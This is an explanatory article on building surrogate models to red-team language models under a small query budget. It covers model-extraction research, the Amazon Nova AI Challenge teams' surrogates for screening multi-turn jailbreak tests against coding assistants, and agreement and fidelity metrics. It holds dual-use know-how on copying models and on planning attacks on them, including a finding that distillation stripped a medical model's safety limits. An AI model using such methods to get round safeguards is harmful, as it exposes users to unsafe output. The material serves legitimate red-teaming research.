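# Surrogate models for black-box red-teaming: imitating a target language model from limited queries

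## What a surrogate model is and why red teams use one

A surrogate model is a model that a tester controls and uses in place of the AI system under test. Testers build surrogates when they can access the real system only by sending it a limited number of messages and reading the replies. The surrogate runs on the tester's own computers, so only computing time limits how many messages the tester can send it. Findings from the surrogate apply to the real system only to the extent that the two behave alike.

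Surrogates for language models (programs that generate text in response to text) are used mostly in red-teaming. A red team plays the adversary and tries to compromise a system, while a blue team defends it and repairs the gaps. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, trace the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s, which served to anticipate Soviet threats. The method spread to computer security and airport security, and then to AI development. Verma and colleagues compare benchmarking to rerunning a program's existing tests, and red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them.

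To test a language model, the red team sends messages designed to draw out replies it shouldn't give, such as working help with a cyberattack. A *failure* is a reply that the test counts as unsafe, and many papers call the frequency of failures the attack success rate. Developers usually combine human and automated testing. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Amazon's report on its own models, describes a process in which a second language model uses human testers' findings to generate more tests, in several languages and over several turns of conversation. The process also checks for false refusals, in which the model turns down a harmless request.

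### Testing from outside

The *target model* is the model under test together with any filters and hidden instructions around it. The definition is broad because, as Verma and colleagues point out, an application often adds retrieval systems, filters and error correction to the model, and effective red-teaming has to cover the whole system. An outside tester could seldom test the parts separately anyway, since a refusal by a filter can look identical to a refusal by the model.

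*Black-box access* means that the tester can send messages and read replies but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its internal activations (the values it computes while producing a reply). The *query budget* is the number of messages or conversations that the tester may send to the target. Prices, rate limits and the work of reading replies all limit it. In the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a 2025 competition in which five university teams tested coding assistants built by five others, each pairing had a limit of 200 conversations. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) attributes this limit partly to the cost and time of human annotation. The red teams said that 200 conversations gave them too little information to adapt their tests to each assistant, so the organisers added 200 unscored conversations per pairing from the second tournament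 onward.

A cap of 200 queries allows only a rough estimate of how often a target fails. If the target fails on 5% of a large set of tests, a random sample of 200 will turn up about ten failures, and the 95% confidence interval for the estimated rate will run from roughly 2% to 8%. Testers without such a cap can run far more tests. In *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of frontier models, every model compared went through the same 11,167 test cases.

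A *single-turn* test consists of one message and one reply. A *multi-turn* test is a conversation, in which the tester reads each reply before writing the next message. *MTSA* (2025), a paper on making models safer in conversation, gives the notation. If q₁, q₂, … are the tester's messages and r₁, r₂, … the target's replies, then the target produces its reply at turn h from everything that came before:

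r_h ~ T( · | q₁, r₁, …, q_{h−1}, r_{h−1}, q_h)

The symbol ~ means that the target draws its reply from a range of possible replies with different probabilities. The *history* is all the messages and replies before the current message q_h. The Nova challenge allowed five messages and five replies per conversation.

A person or a program must then decide whether each reply was a failure. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides automated red-teaming among an attacker model that writes the messages, a target that answers them and a judge that scores the answers. The judge can be a moderation model, which classifies text as harmful or harmless. Organisers of large tests often keep human judges as a backup. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition on 22 models in which automated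 systems gave the first verdict and human experts reviewed appeals. The Nova organisers used a code-analysis tool to detect vulnerable code and a majority vote of three cybersecurity experts to decide whether replies helped with malicious activity.

An automated judge makes errors, and testers do not always know how many. *Thomson* reports that its judge's labels were not calibrated against human judgements, and that the judging model was also one of the models under test. A surrogate trained on a judge's labels learns the judge's mistakes along with the target's behaviour.

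### Three kinds of surrogate

Most surrogates begin as a model that somebody else has already trained on a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues that training on a much smaller set of examples, so that the model adapts to one task. In *distillation* the examples are the outputs of another model, and the new model learns to reproduce them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, divide the copying of a language model into three phases: writing queries, collecting the target's replies, and training the surrogate on the resulting pairs. If T is the target and x₁, …, x_N are the queries, with N no larger than the budget B, the training looks for the surrogate S that minimises

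L(S(x₁), T(x₁)) + L(S(x₂), T(x₂)) + … + L(S(x_N), T(x_N))

where L is a penalty for the difference between the two outputs. Nothing in this sum refers to inputs outside the N queries. How the surrogate behaves elsewhere depends on what it already knew and on how well the queries represent the rest.

A *response imitator* learns to write the replies the target would write. It trains on the target's full replies, paired with the messages and conversation histories that led to them. Given a new message, it produces a complete reply, which a judge must then score as if the target had written it.

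A *decision predictor* learns to predict one property of the target's reply, such as whether it is a refusal. The tester collects replies in the same way but reduces each to a label. The predictor outputs a probability, for example a 0.8 chance of refusal. Predicting a label is much simpler than generating a full reply, so a small classifier may be enough. However, a tester cannot hold a conversation with a decision predictor because it doesn't generate text.

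A *stand-in model* is meant to resemble the target but has not been trained on the target's replies. The tester can pick a public model of similar size and purpose or train one on data from elsewhere. A stand-in writes full replies and uses none of the query budget, but its resemblance to the target is a guess until somebody checks it. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a laboratory example in which researchers trained a test-writing model against one of three openly available models, then measured its results on two targets. In some pairings, the final target had played no part in the training.

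### What a red team does with a surrogate

The simplest use of a surrogate is screening. A team that has 10,000 candidate tests but can run only 200 on the target can run all 10,000 on the surrogate first, then send the target the most promising ones. To choose them, the team needs to rank the tests. A decision predictor provides a ranking directly, while a response imitator or a stand-in model needs a judge to score its responses, which takes more compute. Screening can miss tests that the target would fail, because tests that the surrogate handles safely are never sent to the target.

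To rehearse how a conversation might develop over five turns, a tester needs a surrogate that generates replies, so a decision predictor will not work. Response imitators and stand-in models can both be used, though the imitator is more likely to resemble the particular target.

A team may also want a *scoring model* (often called a reward model), which scores each possible next message by how likely it is to lead to a failure later on. Training one takes the outcomes of many conversations, easily more than a small query budget allows. The surrogate supplies these conversations, so the scoring model can only be as good a guide to the target as the surrogate is. In *Stepwise Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Code LLMs*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a simulated target, trained on another model's safe-coding examples, to filter test data, evaluate tests and train reward models.

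The last use is to estimate how often the target fails. A separate line of research, called active testing, studies how to measure a model's average error from few labelled examples. The ordinary method labels M examples picked at random from a pool of N and averages the error. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) instead chooses the examples one at a time, using surrogate models that the tester retrains as labels come in, and argues that the extra computation can be worthwhile when it lowers the error for the same M. The amount of computation was an obstacle for large language models, but *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports ways of training and running the surrogate that need less computation and still gave low-error estimates. Both papers aim to use fewer correct labels and assume the model under test is freely available. A red team with a limited number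 of queries is also short of the target's replies, so the results apply in principle, but the exact figures do not.

A tester can use a small number of real replies to correct a surrogate's predictions. Suppose a decision predictor gives an average failure probability of 8% over 10,000 tests. This figure describes only the surrogate, so the tester sends the target a random 200 of the tests, none of them used in training. The predictor's average for those 200 is 7%, but the target fails 5% of them. The predictor is two percentage points too high on this sample, so the tester subtracts two points from the 8% and estimates a failure rate of 6% for all 10,000. The more closely the predictions match the target's results from test to test, the less this estimate depends on which 200 were drawn.

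| Surrogate | What goes into it | What comes out | Uses it serves best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response imitator | The target's full replies, with the messages and histories before them | A full reply | Rehearsing conversations; training a scoring model |
| Decision predictor | The same messages and histories, with one label for each reply | A probability, such as that of refusal | Screening tests; estimating a failure rate |
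| Stand-in model | A public model, or training data from other sources | A full reply | Rehearsal, screening and scoring-model training before any queries to the target |

### Early work on copying models

Copying a model through its replies is an older idea than today's language models. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied online services that sold predictions from models customers could not inspect. Many of these services returned a confidence value with each answer, which revealed a lot about the model. For example, a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, computes its confidence p from an input x of d numbers as p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where the d weights w and the constant β are secret. This can be rearranged into ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, a linear equation in w and β. With d + 1 queries, the copier has d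 + 1 equations for d + 1 unknowns and can solve for the model.

Tramèr and colleagues needed between 650 and 4,013 queries to copy models they had set up in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Some kinds of model took up to 100 times as many queries when the service returned only the label, without a confidence value. The researchers were thinking of a thief who wants to avoid the fees or learn about private training data, but they also noted that a copy of a spam or malware detector helps in finding what the detector misses, which is close to a red team's motive.

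In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues built substitute models for this reason. Their target was a handwritten-digit classifier, hosted by MetaMind, that returned only a label. They started one substitute from 150 images in a standard test set and another from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. In each of several rounds, they used the target to label the images, trained the substitute on those labels, and made new images by altering the old ones in the directions that most affected the substitute's output. The hand-drawn set grew to 6,400 labelled images, compared with the 50,000 used to train the target.

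The two substitutes classified only 81.20% and 67.00% of test images correctly. Yet when the researchers used them to design images that would be misclassified, the MetaMind classifier got 84.24% of those from the first substitute wrong and 78.72% of those from the second. In further experiments on traffic signs, the researchers found no strong correlation between a substitute's accuracy and its usefulness for designing such images. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), extended the method to other types of classifier and found that neural networks and logistic regressions could both substitute for every type it studied except decision trees.

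Imitating a large language model has proved more feasible than it once seemed. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work that reached performance like that of GPT-3.5 with minimal resources. Two years earlier, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) estimated that only a handful of companies in the world could mimic its predecessor, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, with a substitute. Copiers can now fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch. A red team also has a smaller task than the one the textbook considered, because its surrogate only needs to resemble the target on the kinds of inputs it tests.

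### From one label to a conversation

*Fidelity* is how often, or how closely, the surrogate's behaviour matches the target's on the same input. It is different from accuracy, which is how often the surrogate is right. For digit classifiers, a tester can measure fidelity by counting how often the two labels match. Written replies are harder to compare, because two replies can differ in every word and both be refusals, or share nearly every word and differ in the one line that makes a reply unsafe. The tester therefore has to decide which kind of similarity matters before measuring fidelity.

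Language models also usually choose their words at random from a range of likely ones, so the same message can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. A message that produces a failure one time in five will look harmless in four out of five queries. A surrogate trained on one reply per message has only one of these random outcomes to learn from for each message.

Free text gives the copier more information per query than a label does, and the hundredfold difference that Tramèr and colleagues found suggests that rich outputs are valuable. But unlike a confidence value, a reply reveals little about how close the target came to refusing. It reveals much more about the target's vocabulary and style, so a surrogate may sound like its target well before it refuses the same requests. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a distilled copy of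 a medical model inherited none of the original's safety limits.

Papernot and colleagues noted that nobody could query every possible image, because M components with K possible values each give K^M inputs. Conversation adds to the difficulty because each message can follow any of a vast number of histories. The target's own words make up half of every history. During a rehearsal the surrogate writes that half, so an early departure from what the target would say changes everything after it. For example, if a surrogate stays close enough to its target with a probability of 90% at each turn, independently of the other turns, it stays close enough throughout a five-turn rehearsal with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

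Training a surrogate and testing the target draw on the same query budget. Suppose a team has 200 single-turn queries and the target fails on 2% of the candidate tests. Random testing would find about four failures. If the team instead uses 100 queries to collect training data, it will find about two failures along the way, and its surrogate will have only those two to learn from. The team can then use the other 100 queries on the tests the surrogate ranks highest. If 10% of those tests produce failures, the total is 12, three times as many as random testing finds. If only 3% do, the total is five, which can't be distinguished from luck. A team can also do better than random testing without a surrogate, through *iterative probing*, in which it queries the target directly and chooses each new query from the results of earlier ones. For a fixed query budget, does a team learn more by building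 a surrogate or by probing the target directly?

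## Surrogates in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge

In the 2025 Amazon Nova AI Challenge, five red teams competed under the same rules and against the same targets. Team Astro, from the University of Texas at Dallas, trained a surrogate on data from earlier rounds. Team SaFoLab, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, built one without using the targets' replies. Both teams described their surrogates in enough detail to show how much a team can do with few queries.

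### Rules and query budget

The challenge consisted of three tournaments and a final. In each tournament, every attacking system met every defending system, which made 25 match-ups. Each match-up was limited to 200 conversations with five replies each, or at most 1,000 replies. The rules that Sahai and colleagues set out capped each message at 800 tokens (words or parts of words). From the second tournament on, the unscored probing phase allowed up to 1,000 more replies per match-up.

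Those extra replies were hard to use for training a surrogate. The rules allowed only automatic adaptation between the probing phase and the scored round, so a team that wanted to retrain its surrogate on the newest replies had to automate every step, including the labelling. Otherwise, the replies could only help in the next tournament, when the defenders would have changed.

The organisers also shuffled the teams' identities for every tournament, so an attacker that had learned how one defender behaved could not tell which of the five defenders in the next tournament was the same system. Sahai and colleagues wanted methods that worked broadly rather than ones tailored to a single opponent's weaknesses, an aim that disfavours surrogates built to imitate a particular target.

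Attackers had data from outside the tournaments. Before each tournament, the organisers held several practice runs and gave the teams the conversation logs and the reports on vulnerable code.

### Why the defenders were hard to copy

All five defenders started from the same coding model, which had 8 billion parameters, or trained weights. Amazon trained it from scratch and shared it only with the defending teams. If the defenders had used a public model, the attackers would soon have recognised it and could have studied its weights on their own computers. Because the model was private, no attacker could build a surrogate by fine-tuning the same base model. Sahai and colleagues say, without giving figures, that attacks devised on public models worked on the custom model at first, which suggests that a public surrogate had some value early on.

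Each team then built a larger system around the model. The rules let defenders change the hidden instructions, classify or rewrite incoming messages, filter or repair the output, and pass a message through several versions of the model in sequence. Carnegie Mellon's system had one component to clean the input, another to deliberate about the request and a third to repair vulnerable code, then a filter based on fixed rules. The Czech Technical University's system sorted requests into benign, malicious and borderline, adjusted the model's instructions accordingly, and generated a second answer if the first failed a check.

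Attackers saw only the final text. Defenders could make the model write out its reasoning before answering and then delete that reasoning, so attackers could not train a surrogate on it.

The defenders also differed widely from one another. In the first tournament, their defence rates (the share of conversations that did not count as a successful attack) were 90.1%, 87.1%, 75.1%, 50.3% and 41.4%. A single surrogate that exactly matched the average of 68.8% would have a defence rate 21 percentage points too low for the strongest defender and 27 points too high for the weakest. The differences between defenders were even larger for individual attackers. One attacker succeeded in 1.5% of its conversations with one defender and 79.0% with another.

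Between tournaments, the defending teams revised their systems, often by training on conversations in which attacks had succeeded. Sahai and colleagues observed that the more successful an attacker had been, the more likely defenders were to train on its attacks. The logs most useful for training a surrogate on a defender's failures were therefore also the most likely to go out of date.

The failures also shifted toward vulnerable code. According to the leaderboards, defenders helped with malicious activity in 587 of the first tournament's 5,000 conversations and in 178 conversations in the third. Conversations with vulnerable code rose from 967 to 1,378 in the second tournament, then fell to 1,039 in the third, where they made up 85% of all unsafe conversations. Defenders usually avoid helping with an attack by refusing. A surrogate that predicts refusals has little to offer on vulnerable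 code, though, because defenders avoid that failure by writing better code.

The verdicts on malicious activity were uncertain. Three experts judged each conversation, and *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) reports that they were unanimous on 73% of 3,900 conversations. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.385. Of the 593 conversations that a majority judged to be successful attacks, 369 had a dissenting vote. A surrogate trained to predict these verdicts would have learned from many close decisions.

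### Team Astro's surrogate

In *COMET*, Team Astro's report in the challenge proceedings, Xu, Li and colleagues describe a surrogate that predicted whether a defender would comply with a message or refuse it. They fine-tuned CodeLlama-7b, a public coding model with 7 billion parameters, close in size to the defenders' model. The surrogate generated text, but the team scored only whether that text was a refusal. Training took about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors, so the team could retrain the surrogate whenever the organisers released new data.

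The data came from the three tournaments, four practice runs and a selection of the organisers' tests of ordinary usefulness. The team split the conversations into pairs of one message and one reply, which gave about 31,000 examples. If all five defenders took part in all seven runs, the examples came from up to 35 versions of the defending systems, with fewer than 900 examples per version on average, compared with 1,000 replies in a single match-up. The report describes one surrogate for all these versions.

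Xu and colleagues split up the conversations because they had observed that defenders mostly judged each request on its own. They also thought a small model would struggle to find the relevant cues in a long history, and they needed more examples. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled about 8,000 replies as refusals and 23,000 as compliant. The team discarded compliant examples at random until the two groups were equal, then used 90% of the remaining examples for training, 5% for validation and 5% for testing.

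The report measures the match with recall and the F1 score. Here *recall* is the share of the defenders' refusals that the surrogate predicted, and *precision* is the share of its predicted refusals that were real. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The team compared three variants of CodeLlama, which performed similarly, and chose the one specialised in Python. The table shows its results as the amount of data increased. The agreement column gives the share of all test messages on which the surrogate and defender matched, calculated from the report's counts of correct and incorrect predictions.

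| Data used | Test messages | Agreement | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament 2, practice run 8 | 385 | 70.6% | 0.811 | 0.738 |
| The above and tournament 3 | 458 | 74.2% | 0.794 | 0.758 |
| The above and practice run 11 | 529 | 73.7% | 0.852 | 0.768 |
| The above and practice run 12 | 599 | 73.0% | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| The above and practice run 13 | 795 | 69.1% | 0.814 | 0.722 |

When trained on the most data, the surrogate correctly predicted the defenders' choice to refuse or answer on 69% of test messages, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its F1 score of 0.722 makes the match look closer than it was, because a model that always predicted refusal would never miss one and would score 0.66 on the same messages. Most of the surrogate's errors were wrong predictions of refusal, which it made for 173 (43%) of the 403 messages that the defenders had answered.

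If the same error rates held for the original 8,000 refusals and 23,000 compliant replies, the surrogate would mark about 14,600 messages as likely to get an answer. The defenders would have answered 90% of those, compared with 74% of all messages, so the surrogate would help a team choose which messages to send. But it would also predict refusals for about 9,900 messages that the defenders answered, and its overall agreement with the defenders would be 63%, compared with 74% for a rule that always predicted compliance.

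The team chose its variant using only the results from the third tournament, which it considered the best data. Recall was 0.946 and the F1 score was 0.804 in that tournament. Together these imply a precision of about 70%, so about three in ten predicted refusals were wrong.

More data did not steadily improve the surrogate's agreement with the defenders. Xu and colleagues suggest that the newer messages and defences were more sophisticated and therefore harder to predict. Pooling the defenders could also have made prediction harder, since two systems can treat the same message differently and the surrogate's input did not identify the system. The table cannot separate these explanations, because each row has a different test set. The test sets are also small, so each agreement figure could be off by three to five points by chance.

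Even the 69% may overstate how well a surrogate would predict new defenders. The team needed predictions about the next tournament, but the test messages came from the same runs as the training messages. Identical messages also recurred in the data, and the team's report does not mention removing duplicates. If the team left them in, some test messages would also have been in the training set.

The team examined two of the surrogate's errors by hand. In one, the surrogate complied with a message that a defender had refused. The message usually came last in a five-turn conversation, and the refusal depended on the earlier turns, which the surrogate never saw. In the other, the surrogate refused a harmless question about automated firmware testing that defenders had answered all six times it appeared. The team attributed this error to too little variety in the data, which may have led the surrogate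 to treat a technical word as a warning sign.

To recover some of the lost history, Xu and colleagues tried joining all five messages of a test conversation into one input. On one set of tests, the surrogate refused between 63% and 89% of the messages when it received them separately, but only 25% of the joined inputs. In past tournaments, by contrast, defenders had refused the last two messages of a conversation about 10% more often than the earlier ones. The team thought the surrogate performed worse on longer inputs. It had also been trained on single messages, not joined ones.

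In the team's wider system, the surrogate did the first round of screening. It ranked messages lower if it predicted that defenders would refuse them, and other models then assessed the rest. Xu and colleagues report that the whole screening process used 70–80% less computation than a naive approach, but they do not isolate the surrogate's share of that saving. They also report attack success rates between 8.5% and 17.5% against four defenders in the third tournament, but no comparison run without the surrogate.

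They conclude that the surrogate had significant trouble replicating the defenders. They attribute this to the small amount of data, the loss of conversation history and possibly the training method, since ordinary fine-tuning may not suit such a small data set. They recommend training on whole conversations, using a larger base model and collecting more replies directly from defenders. If a surrogate would take too many resources, they see a viable alternative in iterative probing, either alone or combined with a surrogate.

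### Team SaFoLab's simulated target

SaFoLab avoided the shortage of replies by training its simulated target without them. Liu and colleagues, who describe the team's system, wanted the simulated target to behave like a careful coding assistant. They collected coding questions from public data sets, all either malicious or likely to lead to vulnerable code. A commercial language model then wrote a safe answer to each, along with its reasoning. The prompt for this "teacher" model included an explanation of what was wrong with the question and a set of security guidelines. The team dropped an example if the service returned an error, which could happen when a question was malicious enough to trigger an immediate block.

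This left 944 examples. The team used 851 of them to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a public 32-billion-parameter model that already wrote out its reasoning before answering. With so few examples, Liu and colleagues thought it better to start from such a model than to teach both reasoning and safe coding. On the other 93 questions, the share of unsafe answers fell from 81% before training to 9% after.

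The result shows that a few hundred examples can make a model much safer on questions of this kind. It does not measure whether the model resembled any of the defenders. A defender might give an unsafe answer to a question that the simulated target handled well, or the reverse, without affecting the 9%. To measure resemblance without using any queries, the team could have run messages from the tournament logs through its model and compared the answers with the defenders' recorded replies.

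The figure is also a rough measure of safety. About eight of the 93 answers were unsafe, which is compatible with a true rate from 4% to 16%. The teacher model was also the judge, on the reasoning that a model able to teach safe coding should recognise it. If the teacher mistook some unsafe answers for safe ones, the simulated target could have learned to give them, and the judge would have missed them. Because all 93 questions were malicious or risky, a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

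Real defenders lost points if they refused harmless requests. The organisers tested them on harmless tasks, scored their usefulness as a fraction of the original model's, and multiplied the defence rate by the fourth power of that fraction. In the first tournament, one defender had a defence rate of 87.1% but a usefulness score of only 74.66%, so its final score was 87.1 × 0.7466⁴, or about 27. The defending teams therefore tried to answer as many harmless requests as they safely could, whereas SaFoLab's model had no harmless questions in its training set.

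Other differences support the same conclusion. The simulated target had four times as many parameters as the defenders' main model, which could make it better at spotting a risky request. It was trained on single questions and answers, while the defenders' models had to handle conversations. But like most of the defenders' models, it was trained on written reasoning about safety, which makes it a more plausible stand-in than an ordinary coding model, though still an untested one.

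### The final ranking

Four attacking teams reached the final, including Astro and SaFoLab, according to Czech Technical University in Prague's *Team AlquistCoder advances to the finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. Neither finished in the top two. PurCL of Purdue University won and RedTWIZ of NOVA University in Lisbon came second, according to Amazon Science's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* (2025). These top two teams had both put much of their effort into adapting their queries to the defender they were attacking. Among the defenders, PurpCorn-PLAN of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won, ahead of AlquistCoder of the Czech Technical University.

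The ranking is not enough to conclude that surrogates are less effective. If the order of the four finalists had been random, there would have been a one-in-six chance that Astro and SaFoLab both missed the top two. The teams also differed in how they wrote their tests, which models they used and how they planned each conversation, and any of these differences could have determined the ranking.

The teams did not divide neatly into those with surrogates and those without. According to Sahai and colleagues, part of RedTWIZ's system used a target model during development. CapitalAI of the University of California, Davis, the only attacking team that missed the final, had built its own defender to practise on.

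The scoring also makes the results harder to interpret. Attackers' scores combined their success rate with the diversity of their successful attacks, so a surrogate that helped a team find many similar failures would have raised its score less than one that helped it find varied failures. In the final, eight expert judges also tested the defenders by hand, reviewed a sample of the attacks for qualities such as novelty, and chose the winners after a discussion. Earlier rounds offer no firmer evidence, because rankings changed widely between tournaments and the published tables don't name the teams.

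Isolating the effect of a surrogate would have required one attacking system to play the same defenders twice, once with its surrogate and once without. The tournament software could run this kind of A/B test, but Sahai and colleagues don't report one.

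## Measuring how closely a surrogate matches its target

Team SaFoLab measured how safely its simulated target answered. Team Astro measured how often its surrogate made the same choice as the defenders. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separated these two questions for copied classifiers. The first is accuracy and the second is fidelity. For a random input x with correct answer y, a target T and a surrogate S:

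accuracy = probability that S(x) = y

fidelity = probability that S(x) = T(x)

A surrogate cannot be both accurate and faithful where the target is wrong, because a faithful surrogate repeats the target's mistakes. A red team is looking for those mistakes, so it needs a faithful surrogate. Surveys do not always distinguish the two goals. For example, Zhao and colleagues list both the agreement rate and the correlation between two models' benchmark results as measures of functional similarity.

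High fidelity doesn't guarantee that the surrogate fails where the target fails. Failures may be a small share of the tests, so a surrogate can match nearly all of the target's safe replies and none of its unsafe ones. Equal failure rates don't guarantee it either. Two models that are each right half the time may get completely different questions wrong, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

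Fidelity also depends on the inputs. Jagielski and colleagues trained ten copies of a clothing-image classifier on the same labelled data, changing only the randomness in training. The copies agreed with one another on 93.4% of ordinary test images, but on only 67.1% of images designed to mislead the original and 60.2% of images of random noise. Red-team tests are also designed to cause errors, so fidelity measured on ordinary messages probably overstates how well a surrogate will match its target on red-team tests.

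### When failures are rare

The simplest measure of fidelity is the *agreement rate*, the share of tests on which the target and the surrogate get the same label. It needs only one reply per test from the target, but it can be very misleading when one label is much more common than the other.

As a worked example, suppose the target fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts and refuses the other 950. A surrogate that always predicts refusal agrees with it 95% of the time and finds none of the failures. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that the two sets of labels would reach by chance:

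κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the agreement rate and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the target fails on a share t of the tests and the surrogate on a share s, then p_e = ts + (1 − t)(1 − s). The scale is the same as for Fleiss's kappa. For the surrogate that always predicts refusal, p_o and p_e are both 95%, so kappa is 0. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination in audio-language models, uses kappa alongside the agreement rate because the agreement rate does not correct for chance.

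Precision and recall, calculated for failures instead of refusals, show what kinds of mistakes the surrogate makes. The table continues the worked example with four surrogates.

| Surrogate | Failures predicted | Of these, real | Agreement | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts refusal | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 | undefined | 0% |
| Picks 50 prompts at random | 50 | 2.5 on average | 90.5% | 0 | 5% | 5% |
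| Finds half the failures | 50 | 25 | 95.0% | 0.47 | 50% | 50% |
| Finds most failures, with many false alarms | 150 | 40 | 88.0% | 0.35 | 27% | 80% |

The surrogate that finds half the failures has the same agreement rate as the one that finds none. The random surrogate's agreement rate is 90.5%, the same figure that *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper on vision models, gives for two observers who are each right 95% of the time and make their errors independently. Kappa separates useful surrogates from useless ones, but a team screening tests might still prefer the surrogate in the last row, which has a lower kappa than the one above it but would find 40 of the 50 failures in 150 queries.

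The same problem occurs in real data. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers of models' written reasoning on 10,276 cases. The classifiers agreed on 73.1% of cases, but kappa was only 0.28. They agreed more often in one group of cases than in another (82.3% versus 80.8%), but kappa was lower in the first group (0.35 versus 0.42).

Kappa is also a fairer measure of Team Astro's surrogate. On the team's balanced test set, the surrogate's 69% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.38. With the original mix of refusals and compliant replies, a rule that always predicted compliance would have had a higher agreement rate than the surrogate, but its kappa would have been 0, compared with about 0.29 for the surrogate.

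Measuring recall precisely takes a large test set because only the target's failures count towards it. If a random test set of 200 replies contains ten failures and the surrogate predicts eight of them, its recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 94%.

### When the target answers at random

When a target's replies vary, two replies to the same prompt can get different labels. Suppose the target refuses a particular prompt 80% of the time. Two independent replies then get the same label with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. An exact copy of the target, replying independently, would therefore match it only 68% of the time, while a surrogate that always refused would match it 80% of the time.

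One remedy is to score the surrogate's probability of refusal instead of a single reply. The *log loss* is −ln p, where p is the probability the surrogate gave to what the target did. In the example, a surrogate that assigns refusal a probability of 0.8 has an average log loss of 0.50, while one that assigns it 0.99 averages 0.93. The correct probability always gives the lowest average. The tester still needs only labels from the target.

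To interpret an agreement rate, a tester needs to know the highest rate that any surrogate could reach. The tester can estimate this limit by sending a random sample of prompts to the target twice. If a is the share of pairs with matching labels, the best possible set of fixed predictions agrees with single replies at a rate between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. The limit is at the bottom of this range if some prompts get each label half the time and the rest always get the same label, and at the top if all prompts are equally random. For example, if 92 of 100 pairs match, the limit is between 92% and 96%, so a surrogate with 88% agreement is only 4 to 8 percentage points below it.

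The first reply in each pair can also serve as an ordinary test, so 100 pairs require 100 extra queries, half of a 200-query budget. Even then, the estimate of 92% could be off by about five points. With 25 pairs, it could be off by about eleven.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this randomness on a larger scale. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, to four public models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, varying the random seed and the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the wording is. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got replies with different labels.

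For one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also compared single replies with the most common label among five replies at the same temperature. The labels matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. A surrogate that always predicted the most common label would agree with single replies at temperature 1 only about 90% of the time. The true limit is probably a little lower, because the five replies include the one being compared. Using the majority label of three replies raised the match to 94.8% but required three times as many queries.

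The randomness varied by topic. Labels were unstable for 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material but for none of the 15 about self-harm. A single ceiling for the whole test set can therefore hide topics on which no surrogate could do well.

Repeated queries measure the target's randomness correctly only if the replies are independent. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against copying that keeps replies independent within one account but links the randomness of similar queries from different accounts. If a target used this defence, its replies to a query repeated across several accounts would match too often, making the target look more consistent than it is.

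### Comparing text and probabilities

A decision predictor can be judged by comparing its labels with the target's, but a response imitator's text must also be compared. *BERTScore* compares two texts by meaning as well as wording. It uses a language model to turn each word or part of a word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, then matches each one with the most similar one in the other text. Averaging these similarities in each direction gives precision and recall, which combine into an F1 score. Researchers often rescale the score so that 0 is typical of unrelated texts and 1 means a perfect match, though rescaled scores can be negative.

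BERTScore needs the target's full reply but no probabilities. It suits red-teaming poorly because it averages over the whole text, so a single unsafe line in a long reply hardly changes the score. Random variation in wording also lowers the score. Even at temperature 0, where the wording should not vary, one of Larsen's models gave five identical replies to only 17.6% of prompts. A tester can allow for this variation by also calculating the BERTScore between two of the target's own replies to the same prompt.

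A *divergence* compares the probabilities behind the replies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(T‖S) = Σ p_T(w) ln( p_T(w) / p_S(w) )

where p_T(w) and p_S(w) are the probabilities that the target and the surrogate give to an output w, such as the next word. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and infinite if the surrogate rules out something the target might say. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by measuring how far each model is from the average of the two. Both preserve information that labels discard. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models that put the chance of an answer at 0.49 and 0.51, which would count as a complete disagreement if a tester kept only the likelier label.

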